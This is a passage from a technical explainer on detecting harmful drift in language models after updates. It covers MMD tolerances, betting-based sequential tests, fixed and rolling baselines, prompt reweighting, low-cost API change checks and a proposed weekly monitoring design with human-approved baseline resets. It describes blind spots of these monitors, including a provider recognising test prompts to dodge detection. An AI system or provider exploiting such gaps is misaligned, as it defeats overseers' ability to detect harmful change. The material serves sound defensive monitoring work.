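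An MMD of 0.05 between activations has no meaning by itself, because the value depends on the kernel, bandwidth and layer. A team can instead compare it with the shifts caused by harmless updates. If the team makes 19 such updates and sets the tolerance at the largest shift, another update of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. With five updates, the chance is 1 in 6.

Even a well-calibrated tolerance can allow a harmful change. In Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports experiment, safe training moved Llama's trait scores 72% as far as dangerous training did. A limit on the total distance activations move that allowed for somewhat longer safe training could easily have allowed the dangerous training too. Tolerances therefore make more sense for behaviour and specific trait scores than for total distance.

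### Changes that come late

A betting test that starts at release can be slow to detect a change a year later. A bettor who stakes half their money each round typically has only about 0.0006 units left after 52 weekly rounds without a change. If their guesses then became 80% accurate, they would take about 56 rounds to reach 20 units, instead of the 16 needed when starting from 1 unit.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a standard remedy, which is to start a new bet with 1 unit in every round and add up the wealth of all the bets. If $r_t$ is the return in round $t$, the total is

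$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t).$$

This total grows even when nothing changes, so an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$ guarantees only an average of at least $1/\alpha$ observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 20 would therefore be far too low for most monitors. A monitor that checks 100 answers a day needs a threshold of 36,500 to guarantee an average of at least a year before a false alarm. Because wealth grows exponentially after a real change, reaching 36,500 takes only about 3.5 times as long as reaching 20.

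The method compares each new observation with a calibration set collected before monitoring begins, so it also needs no second stream from the original model. The guarantee becomes exact only as that set grows, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn what to detect with monitors that track a fixed direction in embedding space. One test used notes drafted by an AI system at a hospital, and doctors' edits to them, from 60 days before and after a known model update. The learning monitors detected the update substantially faster at the same false alarm level. In a test on restaurant reviews, a fixed monitor was slow even though its direction came from text about the topic that had changed. Relying on a few directions chosen in advance therefore risks slow detection.

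### A fixed or a rolling reference

A monitor with a fixed reference compares new data with a sample from release, while one with a rolling reference compares them with recent data, such as last week's. A rolling reference can miss slow drift. For example, if a model's average harmfulness score rises by 0.02 each week and the monitor tolerates changes of up to 0.10, the change from one week to the next is always within the tolerance, even as the total change since release grows past it.

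| Week | Average score | Change since the previous week | Change since week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 2.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 26 | 2.52 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 52 | 3.04 | 0.02 | 1.04 |

The fixed reference triggers an alarm in week 6, and the rolling one never does. Removing the tolerance barely helps the rolling reference. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the team samples 200 new prompts each week, a test against the previous week has 5.5% power, hardly more than its 5% false positive rate. A test against week 0 has 80% power by week 14.

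Longer windows help a rolling monitor somewhat. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows are better for sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift. A rolling reference also helps identify when a sudden change happened.

A fixed reference goes out of date once the team deliberately changes the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may also be inadequate for agents that keep learning after deployment. The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues keeps its baseline until it detects a change, so that evidence can accumulate, and then adopts the newest sample as the new baseline. It took 18 samples to detect a fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but detected larger changes, such as a new model version, at the next sample. However, an automatic reset accepts whatever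 change caused the alarm, so a team worried about harmful drift should require a person to approve each reset and should also keep the original reference.

### Live traffic

When a monitor runs on live traffic, the prompts can change as well as the model. Suppose programming questions rise from 20% to 60% of traffic, and an unchanged model's activations score 1 on average for programming and 3 for everything else. The average score falls from 2.6 to 1.8, and an ordinary two-sample test reports drift.

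A conditional two-sample test asks instead whether the model responds differently to the same kind of prompt. The method that Lee and colleagues use to adjust for nuisance variables also works here. Each new prompt $x$ gets the weight

$$r(x) = \frac{f_{\text{old}}(x)}{f_{\text{new}}(x)},$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the densities of old and new prompts. In the example, programming questions get a weight of 1/3 and other questions a weight of 2, which restores the average to 2.6. Unequal weights add noise, so 1,000 new prompts are worth only about 600.

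Reweighting assumes that the old and new prompts cover the same uses. If users start asking for legal advice for the first time, $f_{\text{old}}$ is zero for those prompts, so their weight is zero and the test leaves them out. If an old use disappears, the new sample has no prompts of that kind to reweight. In practice, the team also has to estimate the weights from separate data.

In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) developed a test that identifies the inputs for which two systems differ. It allows repeated testing and data that are not independent, but it needs assumptions about how smoothly responses vary with the input. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) adds a tolerance to a conditional test.

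A fixed prompt set avoids the problem of shifting inputs but misses new uses. A team that still has the old checkpoint can do better by running a sample of this week's prompts through both versions. The inputs are then identical and include the new uses, so the samples don't need reweighting.

Live traffic can also break the assumptions behind the betting guarantee, for example if weekday and weekend users ask different questions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that betting-based detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tried. It recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee.

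### Cheap checks from outside

Customers can't see a provider's activations, but they can test its outputs cheaply. One of the cheapest ways to do this is log-probability tracking, the one-letter method by Chauvin and colleagues. It works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter service returned them.

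*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text. It uses "border inputs", very short prompts for which two or more first output tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, numerical noise makes an unchanged model switch between those tokens, while even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The method samples five such prompts 50 times each at the start and three times each at every later check.

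The table shows the cost of checking hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and the AUC for telling original models from slightly altered ones. The border-input figures come from a larger set of models and changes than the other figures.

| Method | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model Equality Testing (MMD on completions) | $146 | 0.67 |
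| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |

For a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, the border-input method still had an AUC of 0.87. LoRA updates are probably harder to detect with log-probability tracking because they change the weights much less. In one small model, a single step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a single LoRA step.

An hourly monitor needs a low false positive rate as well as a high AUC, because 8,760 tests a year at a 5% false positive rate would produce about 438 false alarms. Both teams therefore used stricter rules in the field. Log-probability tracking flagged a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and it found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in more than four months. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, the providers either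 didn't reply or wouldn't give details. The monitor compared neighbouring 24-hour windows, so it could have missed slow drift.

The border-input study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to a larger one.

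These checks can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or a harmful update from a harmless one, so an alarm gives customers a reason to rerun their important evaluations. The checks use only the first output token from a few short prompts, so they could miss changes that affect only long conversations or particular topics. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep using the old model only for those.

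### One monitoring design

Suppose a company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA every week on new customer-service conversations. The company has the weights and every old checkpoint. The design suggested here combines the methods above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Fix the measurement.** The team chooses 500 prompts, including neutral ones, ones that resemble the fine-tuning data, and harmful and harmless ones with labels. It keeps the template, layer, token position and number format constant. Each week it reruns the reference checkpoint, so that it can detect changes in hardware. It also runs 200 recent customer prompts through both versions to cover new uses.
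2. **Measure harmless change.** Before monitoring starts, the team makes 19 fine-tuning runs on carefully checked conversations, each as long as a normal quarter, and saves 13 weekly checkpoints from each.
3. **Take four readings a week.** One is the MMD between the reference and current activations, which is less likely than a classifier's accuracy to reach its ceiling after every update. The other three are changes in the scores for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility. Formality and humour directions serve as controls.
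4. **Set one alarm threshold.** The team divides each reading by its typical size at the same week in a few extra harmless runs. It then records the largest value that each of the 19 runs reaches in any reading and any week. The alarm goes off if the live model exceeds all 19 values. If its updates resemble the checked ones, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20 per quarter, even with 13 weekly checks of four readings.
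5. **Refit the probes.** Every week, the team also fits a new harmfulness probe to the labelled prompts and compares its AUC with the frozen probe's.

After an alarm, the pattern of readings suggests where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Only MMD is high | A change that the trait scores don't cover | Read answers to the prompts with the most extreme witness values |
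| Trait and control scores all moved | A general offset | Check the measurement and the mix of training data |
| Trait scores moved much more than controls | A change related to the trait | Test that behaviour first |
| Frozen probe got worse, refitted probe did not | A stale probe | Replace or realign the probe |

None of these patterns rules out harm, so every alarm also triggers a behavioural test. The team gives the same prompts, including some that resemble the fine-tuning data, to the current model and the original release. If the model has a reasoning option, the team tests with it on and off. The team can use the auditing test with a tolerance based on harmless changes in sampling settings. The betting method lets the team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or collect more answers if it isn't. If there is no alarm, the team should report the test's minimum detectable drift.

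The judge that scores the answers can drift too. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. The monitored model can't affect those scores, so if they change, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

At the end of each quarter, the team runs the behavioural test whether or not there has been an alarm, because behaviour can change even when the internal readings don't. If the model passes, a person can approve it as the next reference for activations. The behavioural test always compares the model with the original release, so a series of small, approved changes can't add up unnoticed.
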